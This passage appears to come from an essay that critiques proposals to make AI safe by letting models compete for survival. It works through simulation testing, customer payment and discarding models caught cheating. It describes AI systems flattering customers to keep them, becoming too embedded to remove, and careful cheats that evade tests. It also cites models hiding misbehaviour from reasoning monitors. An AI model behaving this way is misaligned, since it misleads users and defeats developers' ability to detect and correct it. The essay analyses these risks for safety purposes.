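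One answer is to let agents fail in simulation, where nobody gets hurt. The agents will then adapt to the simulation, and if they can tell it apart from the real world, selection can favour good behaviour in the simulation alone, as it did with Ofria's organisms. Even if they can't tell, simulation can miss rare failures. An agent that fails once in every 1,000 trials on average would still pass 3,000 independent trials without a failure about 5% of the time. At a million jobs a day, that agent would fail about 1,000 times.

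Müller and colleagues object to breeding AI systems on similar grounds. They argue that people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophes. Boudry replies that breeders have always worked this way, choosing dogs by looks and temperament with no idea of the genetics. That is true, but Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that unexpectedly turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. A farmer can dig up a poisonous crop, but it may not be possible to remove an AI system that copies itself.

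Aviation became safe with relatively few crashes because investigators worked out what had caused each accident, and engineers and regulators used the findings. They learned far more from each crash than they would have by just waiting for dangerous airlines to go bankrupt.

### Customers as judges

Dodgson and colleagues suggest replacing storage with money, which the agent could spend on more storage and computing power. This seems to solve the problem of purpose, because an agent that has to earn its living must do something people will pay for. Money in the bank is also harder to fake than a test score. But stolen money would keep the agent running too, and even honest payments reflect what customers believe they are getting, which may differ from what they get.

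Suppose two assistants each advise 100 people on their business plans, and 30 plans in each group are bad. The first tells those 30 owners that their plans are bad, and half of them leave in annoyance, so it keeps 85 customers. The second praises every plan. All 30 bad businesses fail, but only 10 owners blame the assistant and leave, so it keeps 90. These numbers are invented, but flattery keeps more customers whenever more people leave over criticism than over failures they blame on the assistant.

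Continued use is a poor test of whether something works when its users can't easily tell. Gwern compares farming with traditional medicine. Farmers see the harvest every year and depend on it, and farming methods became fairly good. Patients mostly recover or die whatever the healer does, and people used traditional medicine for centuries even though hardly any of it works, apart from simple things like setting broken bones. By this comparison, continued use is a better test of an AI system that writes software, which customers can run, than of one that gives advice about health or investments.

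An agent can also stay in use because removing it is painful. Hendrycks imagines agents that become embedded in power grids, financial systems and people's private lives, or take on human traits that arouse sympathy. A company might keep paying for such an agent long after the company stopped wanting it.

### Discarding the models that get caught

Under a more modest proposal, developers keep the reward function but also select which whole models survive. They train several models, test them all for cheating, and discard those they catch. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to discard deceitful systems anyway. They quote Domingos's view that a system that didn't do what we want "would be severely unfit and soon die ...".

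Much depends on how well the developers can detect cheating. Suppose that 60 of 100 models are honest, 30 cheat carelessly and 10 cheat carefully, and that a round of tests catches 90% of the careless cheats and 10% of the careful ones.

| | Before testing | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest models | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Careless cheats | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Careful cheats | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
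| Cheats as a share of all models | 40% | 17% | 12% |
| Careful cheats as a share of all cheats | 25% | 75% | 96% |

The tests select for honesty, since the share of cheats drops by more than two thirds, but they also select for not getting caught. Nearly all the remaining cheats are of the kind the tests miss. Detected cheats fall from 28 in the first round to about 4 in the second, so developers who see only those figures could easily think the problem was almost solved.

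So far, cheating has brought no advantage. In practice developers also prefer models that perform well, and cheating can raise a model's scores. Let $b$ be the number of successors that an undetected cheat gets for each successor of an honest model, and $d$ the chance of detection. Cheats become rarer relative to honest models only if

$$b\,(1-d)<1$$

With $b = 1.2$, careless cheats have a value of 0.12 and almost disappear. Careful cheats have a value of 1.08, so they increase with every generation despite the tests. Developers would need to catch more than a sixth of the careful cheats to make their numbers fall.

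Boudry and Friederich discuss a version of this objection in which a selfish AI realises what its developers are looking for and hides its motives. They reply that the argument is close to circular, because an AI would hide selfish motives only if it already had them. But the table doesn't depend on motives, and Ofria's organisms evolved to evade his test without having any. Their better reply is that selfishness could build up over many generations only if developers kept missing it, when they could be improving their tests. If the chance of catching careful cheats rose to 50%, the cheats' value would fall from 1.08 to 0.6.

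Boudry also argues that a language model's deception differs from an animal's because the model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone, and finds this reassuring. But if developers discard the models they catch deceiving people and build successors from the rest, a model's spread does depend on whether it fools them.

That feedback is weak if developers use the test results only to discard models. Choosing one model out of eight provides at most three bits of information, or three yes-or-no answers. This is enough to favour concealment that one of the eight already practises, but not to build up an elaborate new form of it. Training on the test results provides much stronger feedback because it can adjust the model thousands of times. Brennan and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning.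 When the pressure was strong enough, the models kept misbehaving but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning.

This is a reason to keep some tests for cheating out of training and use them only to reject models. The separation is hard to maintain because a company that has spent heavily on a model is unlikely to abandon it after catching it cheating. The company will probably change the training and test again. If it repeats this until a model passes, it is still training on the test, only more slowly.
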